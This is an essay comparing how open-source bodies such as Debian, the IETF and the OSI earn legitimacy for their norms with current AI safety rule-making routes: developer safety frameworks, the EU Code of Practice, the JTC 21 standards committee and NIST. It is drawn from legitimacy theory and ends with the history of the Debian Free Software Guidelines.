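# What open-source norm-setting teaches about legitimacy in AI safety standards

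## The bodies, and what makes a norm legitimate

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code. The communities that build it also write texts about how programs should behave, which licences count as open and who settles disputes. Some of these texts are followed well outside the communities that wrote them. Browser makers implement specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and company lawyers check licences against a list kept by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), although in most cases no law requires them to.

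A norm is a written rule, definition or standard that a community expects its members to follow. AI safety norms are the rules on how AI developers must test, limit, secure or report on dangerous systems. The people who write them often want companies to comply but cannot force them to, which is roughly the position the open-source bodies started in. People who write norms without that power need legitimacy, the standing that gives others reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it.

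### Four bodies

Debian is both an operating system and the association of volunteers that makes it. According to Debian's official history, Ian Murdock founded the project on 16 August 1993, when the idea of a Linux "distribution" (the Linux kernel packaged with the programs that make it usable) was still new. He thought that existing distributors were advertising features that did not work, so he set up an entirely open process in which contributors looked after the components they knew, according to Internet News' *Debian Celebrates 10 Years of Innovation*. The project writes packaging policy, a Social Contract and the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which set the licence terms its software must meet. Delegates appointed by the elected leader must approve new developers. Debian had 1,045 developers in August 2026, according to the tally for its *General Resolution* on AI-generated contributions.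 A General Resolution is a binding vote of all developers. Under the constitution that Debian (2022) ratified in March of that year, such a vote can overturn the leader's decisions by an ordinary majority. Overturning a decision of the Technical Committee, a panel of up to eight developers that settles technical disputes, takes a two-to-one majority. Leaders serve for a year; Debian (2026) announced in April that Sruthi Chandran had won the latest election.

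The IETF began in January 1986 among researchers around ARPANET, the US Defense Department's experimental network, and within two years it was open to anyone interested, according to Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) in *From TCP/IP to MCP*. It maintains most of the protocols that the internet runs on and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). It has no membership, and governments have no formal role. People take part as individuals, though technology companies pay some of them to do it full-time. They join working groups, which are open to anyone and draft specifications on public mailing lists. A working group's chairs decide when it has reached rough consensus, meaning that the group has addressed every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. Meetings give only a sense of the room, according to the IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial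 Guide to Participating in the IETF*, and the group confirms its decisions on the mailing list. A steering group gives final approval. The IETF's own introduction describes its standards as voluntary and says that it does not control or patrol the internet.

Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens started the OSI in February 1998, weeks after the browser company Netscape announced that it would release its source code. They wanted a name for this way of developing software that would appeal to businesses and have a fixed meaning. The OSI maintains the Open Source Definition, a set of ten licence criteria adapted from Debian's guidelines, and a list of the licences that meet them. Anyone may argue about a licence on the OSI's public review list, but the board of directors decides whether to approve it.

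Two industry groups, the Open Source Development Labs and the Free Standards Group, merged in 2007 to form the Linux Foundation, so that Linux would have a single neutral home. The foundation now hosts many other projects, often through "directed funds" with their own budgets and charters, and the projects write most of the specifications. Anyone can generally contribute code or comments, but members who pay more have more influence over money and strategy. Bucknall and colleagues describe one such fund, the Agentic AI Foundation, set up in December 2025 to look after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format AI agents use to call external tools. Its eight "platinum" members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one person to the governing board. The "gold" members share one seat, and the cheaper tiers have none. Six core maintainers make the final technical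 decisions on MCP itself, and two lead maintainers, who hold the post for life, have ultimate authority over its direction and governance.

### Definitions, standards, process rules and laws

People who disagree about whether a norm "binds" are often thinking of different kinds of text.

A definition settles what a word covers. Under the Open Source Definition, a licence that forbids commercial use is not open source. Its author can still use it, and loses only the label and whatever customers and goodwill the label brings.

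Engineers write technical standards so that one person's product will work with another's. For example, the IETF published the standard for HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, in 2000. Browsers fail to connect securely to a site that implements HTTPS incorrectly, but nobody fines the site.

A process rule governs how a community makes its decisions. Debian, for example, requires a three-to-one majority to replace a founding document. The rule applied in the August 2026 vote because one option would have banned AI-generated contributions through the Social Contract, which is a founding document. That option would have failed even under a simple majority, since 144 voters ranked it above "none of the above" and 257 ranked it below.

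A law applies to people whether or not they joined anything, and the state can penalize those who break it. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, for instance, manufacturers must deal with security flaws in the connected products they sell, and authorities can fine those that do not.

A norm can move between these categories without any change to its text. HTTPS was optional for most websites. Then the payment card industry required it for handling card payments, and the US government required it for all federal websites by the end of 2016, as Bucknall and colleagues relate. A choice that engineers had made on a mailing list in the 1990s now had close to the force of law over people who had never heard of the list. So it matters how a norm is made, even while it is still voluntary.

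### Input, output and process

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. The right to rule means that the people subject to the rules have a content-independent reason to follow them, one that holds whatever they think of a particular rule. For example, someone who has joined a club and agreed to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds pointless.

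The best-known account of where such reasons come from is Fritz Scharpf's. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) treats Lincoln's "government by the people" and "government for the people" as two separate arguments for obeying. The first, input legitimacy, is that a decision deserves acceptance because it came from the preferences of those it governs. The second, output legitimacy, is that it deserves acceptance because it solves a common problem they could not have solved alone, and because safeguards keep those in charge from serving themselves. Scharpf treats output legitimacy as a full source of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) argued that economic integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, although their elections had not changed.

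Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Consensus is strong on input legitimacy, since people have little reason to object to something they agreed to. But where interests conflict, the search for agreement may block any effective solution. Majority voting gets more done but needs more justification. Scharpf thinks it is acceptable only where the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which requires a shared sense of being one community. The two oldest bodies here fit this fairly well. Debian vets its members and lets them vote, while the IETF has no members and so would have no agreed electorate.

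In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt pointed out that this leaves a gap between what goes into a decision and what comes out. She called the missing part "throughput". A plainer name is process legitimacy, the acceptance a body earns by how it makes decisions. She judges it by whether the process works efficiently, holds decision-makers accountable, lets outsiders see what is happening, includes those with a stake, and is open to consultation.

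Her more interesting claim is that strong participation can sometimes make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation, but a good process can't make up for poor results or thin participation. A corrupt, biased or incompetent process, however, discredits both the participation and the results. Schmidt argues this from scholarship on the EU and does not measure it, but it seems plausible for many other institutions. Careful minutes would not have rescued a protocol that did not work, while a chair who buried an objection could discredit a good protocol with everyone who heard about it.

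One objection to applying these theories to volunteer bodies is that they are theories of government, and governments can force people to comply. Scharpf himself notes that unions, clubs and groups such as Greenpeace have little power over their members beyond voluntary compliance, unless the law backs them. If people can leave, such bodies may need hardly any legitimacy.

That is partly right. Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that a rule needs more legitimacy the more it burdens the people under it. He suggests this is why few Europeans worried about the legitimacy of European institutions for decades, since the early policies did not seem to hurt anything they cared about much. Most packaging rules are like that. But leaving gets harder as a norm spreads. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states' consent to the World Trade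 Organization counts for little because staying out would hurt them so much. A phone maker that dislikes the internet's basic protocols has no more real choice. So a body that begins as a club can come to need a justification it didn't need before, simply because its norms succeeded. An AI safety norm might delay a company's product, in which case it would need much of that justification from the start.

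### Judging bodies that no electorate chose

Voters don't elect the IETF, and they couldn't, because its rules affect everyone who goes online. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies with a similar problem, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. They argue that such institutions can be legitimate without being democratic, since no worldwide electorate exists, and that the consent of states is not enough to make them legitimate. They offer three criteria instead.

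Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not get otherwise, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better without too burdensome a transition. Institutional integrity means that its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. On this account, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. An institution could fail one and remain legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough.

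Comparative benefit and integrity are the criteria that matter most for standards bodies. In the 1980s the internet's protocols competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an official alternative backed by the European Community, national telephone administrations and firms including IBM. OSI's committees aimed to finish complete specifications before anyone had built them, and compromises between national delegations made the result so complex that separate implementations struggled to work together. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many of those committees were organising their work by email over the protocols they were trying to replace. OSI lacked comparative benefit despite its official backing. Integrity is the more awkward criterion for the bodies behind the internet's protocols, because a body that prides itself on openness has to worry if a few companies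 dominate its discussions in practice.

Outsiders usually cannot check these things directly, so Buchanan and Keohane propose looking at how an institution treats people who try. They compare it to buying a used car, where a buyer may fairly assume the worst if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect it. An institution should therefore publish reasons for its important decisions and make information available to critics as well as to its official overseers. Accountability alone is too weak a test, because it also matters who the institution is accountable to. They observe that the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors. Critics must be able to contest who the overseers are and what standards they apply, and the institution must be able to change both.

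Buchanan and Keohane also expect the continuing consent of democratic states, a requirement that does not fit Debian because no state created it. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the criteria to places with neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which suggests that they can work without state consent. The lecture was about such places, though, so it is less clear whether the criteria suffice for a body made up largely of engineers, some of them on company salaries.

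### Why compliance proves little

It is tempting to skip all this and point at the numbers. If millions of people follow a norm, surely they accept it.

People may follow a norm only because it is convenient. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the rule of the road. Once everyone drives on one side, self-interest is enough to keep drivers there, and the question of legitimacy doesn't arise. Protocols are somewhat similar, because each one becomes more useful as more people adopt it. This network effect can hold people to a bad norm as firmly as to a good one. Unencrypted HTTP, the older way of fetching web pages, exposed users to eavesdropping and tampering, yet half of the most popular websites still used it by default in 2017. Few of their owners can have kept it because they thought it legitimate. It worked, and certificates for the secure version had long cost money and effort.

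Adoption also varies widely among the IETF's own standards. IPv6, its replacement for the internet's original addressing scheme, has been a standard since 1998 and reaches about half of users. DNSSEC, a set of extensions that lets computers verify the internet's directory of names, dates from 2005 and remains at single-digit adoption. Yet practically everyone uses TCP/IP, which the IETF also maintains. Since the same body is behind all three, uptake can't be a measure of its legitimacy. The differences in uptake mostly reflect how burdensome it is to adopt each standard before others do.

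A better test follows from Scharpf's 2003 definition, in which people who regard a rule as legitimate feel obliged to comply even when it goes against their interests and they could easily escape punishment. The most informative cases are therefore those where a norm hurts somebody who could get away with ignoring it. Even these cases only show what people believe, and people can be wrong about who has the right to rule, so the procedure itself still needs examining.

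### Three questions for any procedure

A procedure can look fine on paper and still fail in practice in how it treats dissenters, keeps powerful interests from taking over, or corrects mistakes. All three are easier to see in a small case.

Suppose a sailing club of eighty members requires everyone afloat to wear a full lifejacket once the wind passes force 4. Within a month everyone complies, because the hire desk will not hand over a boat otherwise. Their compliance therefore does not help answer any of the three questions.

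One member, who races dinghies, objects that a bulky jacket can trap a sailor under a capsized hull and that a slim buoyancy aid would be safer. The club could simply outvote her, or it could test both in a swimming pool, write down why it accepted or rejected her point, and let her appeal to someone who did not draft the rule. If she still loses, she can leave and start a club with her own rules. The equivalent in software is a fork, a copy of a project that its dissenters continue independently. Leaving is a realistic option only if there is another slipway nearby, so the club owes her a better answer if there is none for fifty miles.

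The boat-hire firm, which pays for the rescue launch, wants the threshold set at force 6 because jackets cost money and put off customers. Four of its employees join the drafting committee as individuals and attend every meeting, while members with jobs and children miss some. This is capture, in which the interests that a norm ought to bind control the process that sets it. It can happen without bribery or any breach of procedure. The club might limit how many seats one employer's staff can hold, or pick the committee by lot.

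After the first season, the club's log shows two near-drownings, both in light winds in April. The danger was cold water, but the rule is based on wind. The club can only learn this if someone keeps the log and lets members read it. Whether it then acts depends on who may reopen the question and how many votes a change needs. Requiring three-quarters of the votes would make it hard for the hire firm to loosen the rule, but also hard for anyone to correct it.

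## How AI safety norms are written today

Unlike the sailing club, which had one committee and one rulebook, a company that trains a large AI model in late 2026 has to deal with a safety policy it wrote itself, a European code of practice, a set of European standards that is still incomplete, and American guidance that Congress may one day replace with law. For each, it helps to ask who drafts the text, who may comment, who decides, and what someone who loses the argument can do next.

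### Developers' own frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. In most of them, the company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. It tests its models for signs of that capability and commits to tighter security or limits on use once a model has it.

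Staff at AI companies write the companies' safety policies. They may consult outside experts, but they have no general duty to publish a draft, collect comments or answer them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. An employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can complain internally, but an outsider has nobody to appeal to. Companies can also rewrite their policies at any time, as several have done.

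The law has started to rely on these texts. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within thirty days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. A company can now break the law by breaking its own rules, though the statute lets the company decide most of what those rules contain. HTTPS also went from voluntary to compulsory, but its engineers were writing rules for others as well as themselves.

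### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and stricter ones for the most powerful of them. Because the Act states these duties briefly and in general terms, it has the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, bring companies and others together to write a code of practice that spells them out. Signing and following the code is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the duties.

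Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and nearly a thousand people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, in mid-November, just before Christmas and in March 2025, and took written comments after each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

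Companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access, since most other participants had only written comments and some large online meetings. The chairs had a decent reason for the workshops, because they could hardly judge whether a test was feasible without asking people who run such tests. But capture also tends to begin this way, when only the people a rule will bind know whether it can work.

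Nobody voted on the text. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and participants who disagreed could not appeal. The European Commission and a board of representatives from national governments then judged whether the code was good enough, and the Commission's *General FAQ* records that the Commission endorsed it. Companies then chose whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that did in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

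A company that refuses the code must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but a researcher who thinks the code is too weak has no comparable way to contest it.

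The code also relies on the developers' own policies. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. In it, they must define tiers of risk and justify the point at which they would call a risk unacceptable, but they choose that point themselves.

### JTC 21, the European standards committee

For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU uses an older method. Since 1985 its product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. These bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has checked a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption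 of conformity", which means that the authorities start by assuming they meet the law.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write their standards on AI. The national bodies appoint the experts. Working groups draft by consensus, which in formal standardisation means roughly that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. A draft then goes to an Enquiry, in which national bodies consult at home, anyone interested can comment, and the national bodies say whether they approve. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the resulting draft.

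The Commission observes this work but has no vote. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers with JTC 21. They explained the Act to the experts but did not draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not cover the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk.

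If a finished standard is poor, the Commission can decline to list it and write its own "common specifications" instead. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to write any at that stage. After a listing, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, but a company, trade union or private citizen cannot. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

The standards were due by August 2025, but CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that April that the work would run into 2026. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to take force in August 2026, while the first standards were expected in the third or fourth quarter of that year. The slides attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had joined without ever having drafted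 a standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission announced a package in November 2025 to reduce the burden of its digital rules. Part of the package would have postponed the high-risk rules so that companies did not have to comply before the standards existed.

By then CEN and CENELEC had already changed their procedure. On 30 September 2025 the governing technical board froze new proposals that were not tied to the Commission's request, according to ETUC. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further changes the board made in mid-October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the Enquiry on a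 draft went well, the draft would skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported within days that several of the key people involved opposed the move. Critics thought it weakened the principle of consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that only people already doing the work would join the small group, and that the Enquiry remained open to everyone.

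That reply addresses secrecy better than consensus. Suppose someone points out during the Enquiry that a test in the draft does not detect the fault it is meant to. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, the committee can publish it with the faulty test, companies can start to rely on the standard once the Commission lists it, and the objector has to wait for a second edition. The IETF would not consider this rough consensus, because the objection stays unanswered until after the standard is in use.

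The shortcut produced a standard on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The equally important standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for Enquiry only in May 2026, and the German standards body DIN was still taking public comments on it in November. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal for standards, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 still in development.

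Outsiders have trouble finding out who wrote any of these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, and the Commission answered that it did not hold them. CEN-CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct, presented by the chair at the start of every meeting, forbids participants to reveal who said what or whom they work for. According to the Commission, a 2025 questionnaire showed that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities, but the results are on the same internal platform.

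The group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more open. She could not have ordered CEN and CENELEC to do so because they are private organisations and her powers cover only EU institutions.

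### NIST and Congress

The United States has relied mostly on guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one. NIST's staff wrote it, and anyone could comment on the drafts or attend the workshops. The framework is voluntary, so companies have no decision to appeal. In 2025 NIST also began a trial of "zero drafts", in which it gathers ideas from the public, writes a first text and passes it to a private standards body to finish.

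NIST is part of the executive branch, so its instructions change with the administration. President Biden's 2023 executive order told it to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to rescind what they had done under it. It then asked for public comments on a new plan and received more than 8,700. The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Those references had been added after an open consultation, but an instruction from the White House was enough to mark them for removal.

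Faveri and colleagues found that no federal law or regulation applied to systems like large language models in late 2025. Several bills before Congress would change that. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it. Under a law of this kind, elected politicians would decide the main rules, civil servants would fill in the details after a public consultation, and a company could take the agency to court.

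The table sets the four routes against the questions about dissent, capture and correction.

| Route | How it treats dissenters | What guards against capture | How it corrects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Staff can complain internally; outsiders have no formal channel | Very little, since the company writes the rules that bind it | The company can revise at any time; in California it must publish and explain material changes |
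| Code of Practice | Written comments on three drafts, but no appeal against the chairs' choices | Independent chairs and Commission approval, though model providers had separate workshops | The AI Office can start a revision; outsiders have no right to reopen the text |
| JTC 21 | Comments in working groups and the Enquiry, some of which may wait for the next version; formal objections only from member states and Parliament | Consensus rules and EU money for consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups, but no public list of who works for whom | New editions; the Commission can refuse, restrict or withdraw a listing |
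| NIST and Congress | Anyone can comment on NIST's drafts; courts could hear appeals if Congress created a regulator | Civil servants draft in public, but the White House can redirect them | NIST can revise its guidance quickly; changing a statute takes another vote in Congress |

### The case for private standards

On three of these routes, private people, appointed or self-appointed, do most of the drafting. Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend this approach in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favoring standards that open, mixed bodies write by consensus and firms adopt voluntarily. They ask which of the available imperfect options does best, since no regulator is likely to be ideal. An ideal regulator would answer to voters, understand the technology, adapt quickly and enforce its rules at low cost. These qualities conflict, because procedures that keep officials accountable slow them down, and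 the people who know most about AI often have a stake in it. Someone will have to write detailed specifications for AI in any case, even if only judges do so, one lawsuit at a time.

Their doubts about governments rest partly on past failures. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let law enforcement read messages. A researcher found serious flaws, hardly anyone used it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming each system would have a particular use, and had to rework it after the release of ChatGPT. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with far less computing.

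Private standards, by contrast, have to attract users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi became the usual choice because it was faster and had a longer range. Participants who dislike one standards body can also move to another, as Tim Berners-Lee did when he grew tired of the IETF's slow debates and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

The Wi-Fi example doesn't carry over to safety very well. People who chose Wi-Fi got a better connection, whereas a company that adopts a strict safety standard bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards against discrimination may likewise do nothing for a firm's profits. They think firms will adopt such standards anyway because firms fear regulation, courts may treat a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, and the public would turn on a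 company that left a standards body that includes civil society for a more lenient one.

The liability argument seems the strongest of the three because negligence law already exists. The argument from fear of regulation depends on the chance that a legislature will act, and in Congress that chance has not been high. The argument from public anger depends on people noticing which of two obscure committees wrote the standard a company uses.

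JTC 21 also counts against the claim that standards bodies move faster than governments. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law a little over three years later. The committee started work two months after the proposal and took five years to adopt its standard on quality management. Mueller and Yoo could fairly answer that they have a different kind of body in mind, since JTC 21 works to a government's order and its standards carry legal weight. They also warn that speed reduces legitimacy, and that a body in a hurry can shut people out by allowing little time for comment or switching from consensus to majority voting. The October 2025 decision was a mild case of this.

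To limit capture, they propose that standards bodies require consensus within each class of participant. Suppose that civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants and most of them object to a draft. Under the usual definition, a body could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a real effort to resolve the objections. Under the proposed rule, it could not. The proposal is a good one, but somebody would have to decide who belongs to which class, and a consultant with undisclosed clients could join whichever class suited them. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, already sorts its participants by type, and Mueller and Yoo report that people still complain that a few companies have too much influence there.

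### Who may make a value judgement

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and are hard for consumer and civil society groups to influence. On this view, the problem is more basic than capture, because even a perfectly balanced committee of engineers would lack the authority to decide how much discrimination the law should tolerate.

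Mueller and Yoo cite the same paper and also acknowledge that a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable. They think a well-run standards process gives people with different values a structured place to negotiate such questions. Their opponents would say that nobody elected the negotiators and nobody can vote them out.

The new European draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels, according to DIN. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to write down in advance how much more often the software could wrongly reject older applicants than younger ones, because the draft sets no limit. JTC 21 has largely left this judgement to sellers, who have a weaker claim to make it than JTC 21 does, even though critics say JTC 21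 has no right to make it either.

Mueller and Yoo's argument is close to Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit criterion for legitimacy. But Buchanan and Keohane exempted only global bodies from democratic election, because there is no worldwide electorate. The EU and each of its member states have elected parliaments, so the exemption fits the IETF better than a committee that fills in the details of a European statute.

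Mueller and Yoo rightly point out that companies sell AI models across borders. A law passed in Brussels or Washington affects people elsewhere who had no vote on it, if only because developers may not bother to make a separate version for them. Negotiations between governments over cross-border data have stalled repeatedly. A standards body might therefore represent the people affected better than any one parliament, provided anyone really can join. The best-known bodies fall short of this by their own account. The international bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001 admit people mainly through national delegations and charge 199 Swiss francs for a copy of the standard.

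### Two rulings on European standards

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice are relevant to the legal status of the standards that private bodies produce, but the court has not said whether those bodies should make value judgements.

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it with crushed rock from a supplier, and it cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for the rock, given that a private body had written it. In October 2016 the Court answered that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published the reference to it.

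Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, holding that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they were part of EU law.

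These rulings give critics of private standards a strong argument. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint that if a harmonised standard is law, then the people who write it are making law, and citizens can expect to know who they are and what they argued about. The Commission disputes the last step, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it. It concludes that drafts, minutes and agendas fall outside the 2024 ruling, and that it must refuse access to them where disclosure would harm the standards bodies commercially. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

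The Commission's reading is legally defensible, but it gives the public a right to see the text only at about the time it becomes hard to change. Defenders of the system can reply that elected governments and the European Parliament passed the Act, and that the Commission decides which standards to request and whether to accept them. A company's own framework has neither form of public control. But the Commission says that it checks standards against the Act and may not interfere with their technical content. If the acceptable error rate for a hiring tool counts as technical content, no public authority decides it.

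Legislators could set the limits themselves and leave standards bodies to write only the tests. Limits on air pollution work this way. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this approach suits AI because its risks are hard to quantify, and they are probably right about many kinds of harm. It looks more workable for some of the dangers in frontier safety frameworks. Researchers can already roughly measure how much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a legislature could set a limit on that. The strictness of the limit would still depend on whoever designed the test, because a test that is easier to pass would loosen the limit without a vote.

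## Why people follow a definition they could ignore

European AI standards get their force from a statute, but a software company could ignore the licence rules that Debian's volunteers wrote in 1997 without breaking any law. Many companies follow those rules anyway, in the version that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted the next year, and at least one company that stopped following them has since started again.

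### From a mailing list to a definition

Debian promised its users free software before it had settled what counted as free. Software was being called free under licences with different terms, and developers kept asking on their mailing list which licences they could accept. Around the same time, a developer named Ean Schuessler complained to an employee of Red Hat, another Linux distributor, that the company had never spelled out its social contract with the free software community. Bruce Perens, then Debian's leader, decided that Debian should write one. By his account, he sent a draft to the developers' list in June 1997 and spent about a month editing it as suggestions came in. He mentions only that discussion in his later account, but in the announcement he sent out for Debian in 1997, he also reported that the developers then voted to approve the text.

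The document had two parts: a Social Contract, which contained Debian's promises, and the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Perens invited other projects to copy it. In *Linux Distributions and The Free Software Community*, he complained that half a year later no other Linux distribution had published anything similar.

Debian's guidelines spread because of Netscape. According to *History* (Perens, 1999), the company asked Eric Raymond for advice on a licence for its browser, and he insisted that the licence had to meet the guidelines for programmers to take it seriously as free software. When Raymond wanted a definition for the new label "open source" in February 1998, Perens offered him the same text, removed only the references to Debian and announced it on 9 February.

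The OSI therefore started with a text that a community had already argued over and was using every day. The text also required little that was new. Perens had worked mainly from the licences of software already in Debian, and many programs met the definition on the day he published it. But the developers who voted in 1997 thought they were making rules for their own archive, and nobody had consulted the companies whose licences the OSI would later judge by the same rules.

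### What the tests ask of a licence

A licence passes only if it lets people give away or sell the program as part of a larger collection without owing the author a fee. The source code must be available, and the licence must let people modify the program and share the result on the same terms. An author may require others to publish their changes as separate patches, so that the original stays intact. Perens noted in the text that this option was a compromise and that Debian would rather authors did not use it.

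Two tests prohibit discrimination, one against any person or group and the other against any field of activity. The guidelines give business and genetic research as examples of uses that an author may not forbid. An author who opposes the arms trade must still let arms makers use her program.

The rights must reach everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement, and must not depend on the program being part of Debian. Under the ninth test, a licence must not restrict other software distributed with the program, for instance on the same disc. Debian's list ends with three examples of licences it considered free. In 2004 the OSI added a tenth criterion to deal with licences that users accept by clicking a button. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), its only other changes have been minor ones of wording.

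A careful reader can apply most of these tests using only the licence, which made it easy for people who had never met to reach the same answer, at least for ordinary licences.

### Who can refuse

Debian's archive team checks the licence and contents of a new package before it enters the archive. The main archive holds only software that meets the guidelines. Software that fails may still go into an area called "non-free", which Debian hosts but does not count as part of its system. The Social Contract forbids making the system depend on anything there. If Debian does not host a program, users can still get it from its author, but they have to find it themselves.

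Debian's team judges programs as well as licences. In the comments on the LWN article *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a commenter called smcv recalled an author, possibly of the e-mail program Pine, who used a licence that Debian normally accepts but claimed it allowed only copies given away at no charge. Debian classed that one program as non-free.

The OSI, by contrast, rules on licences, and each ruling covers every program that uses the licence. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The License Review process* (2006, last revised 2024), a submitter cannot edit a licence while the public list is discussing it, so changing a sentence means withdrawing the licence and submitting a new version. After about sixty days, a committee judges whether the discussion has reached consensus and makes a recommendation, and the board votes on it. The board can go against the list. A participant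 pointed out in *moving to an issue tracker*, a message to reviewers, that the board had approved licences despite objections from well-respected community members.

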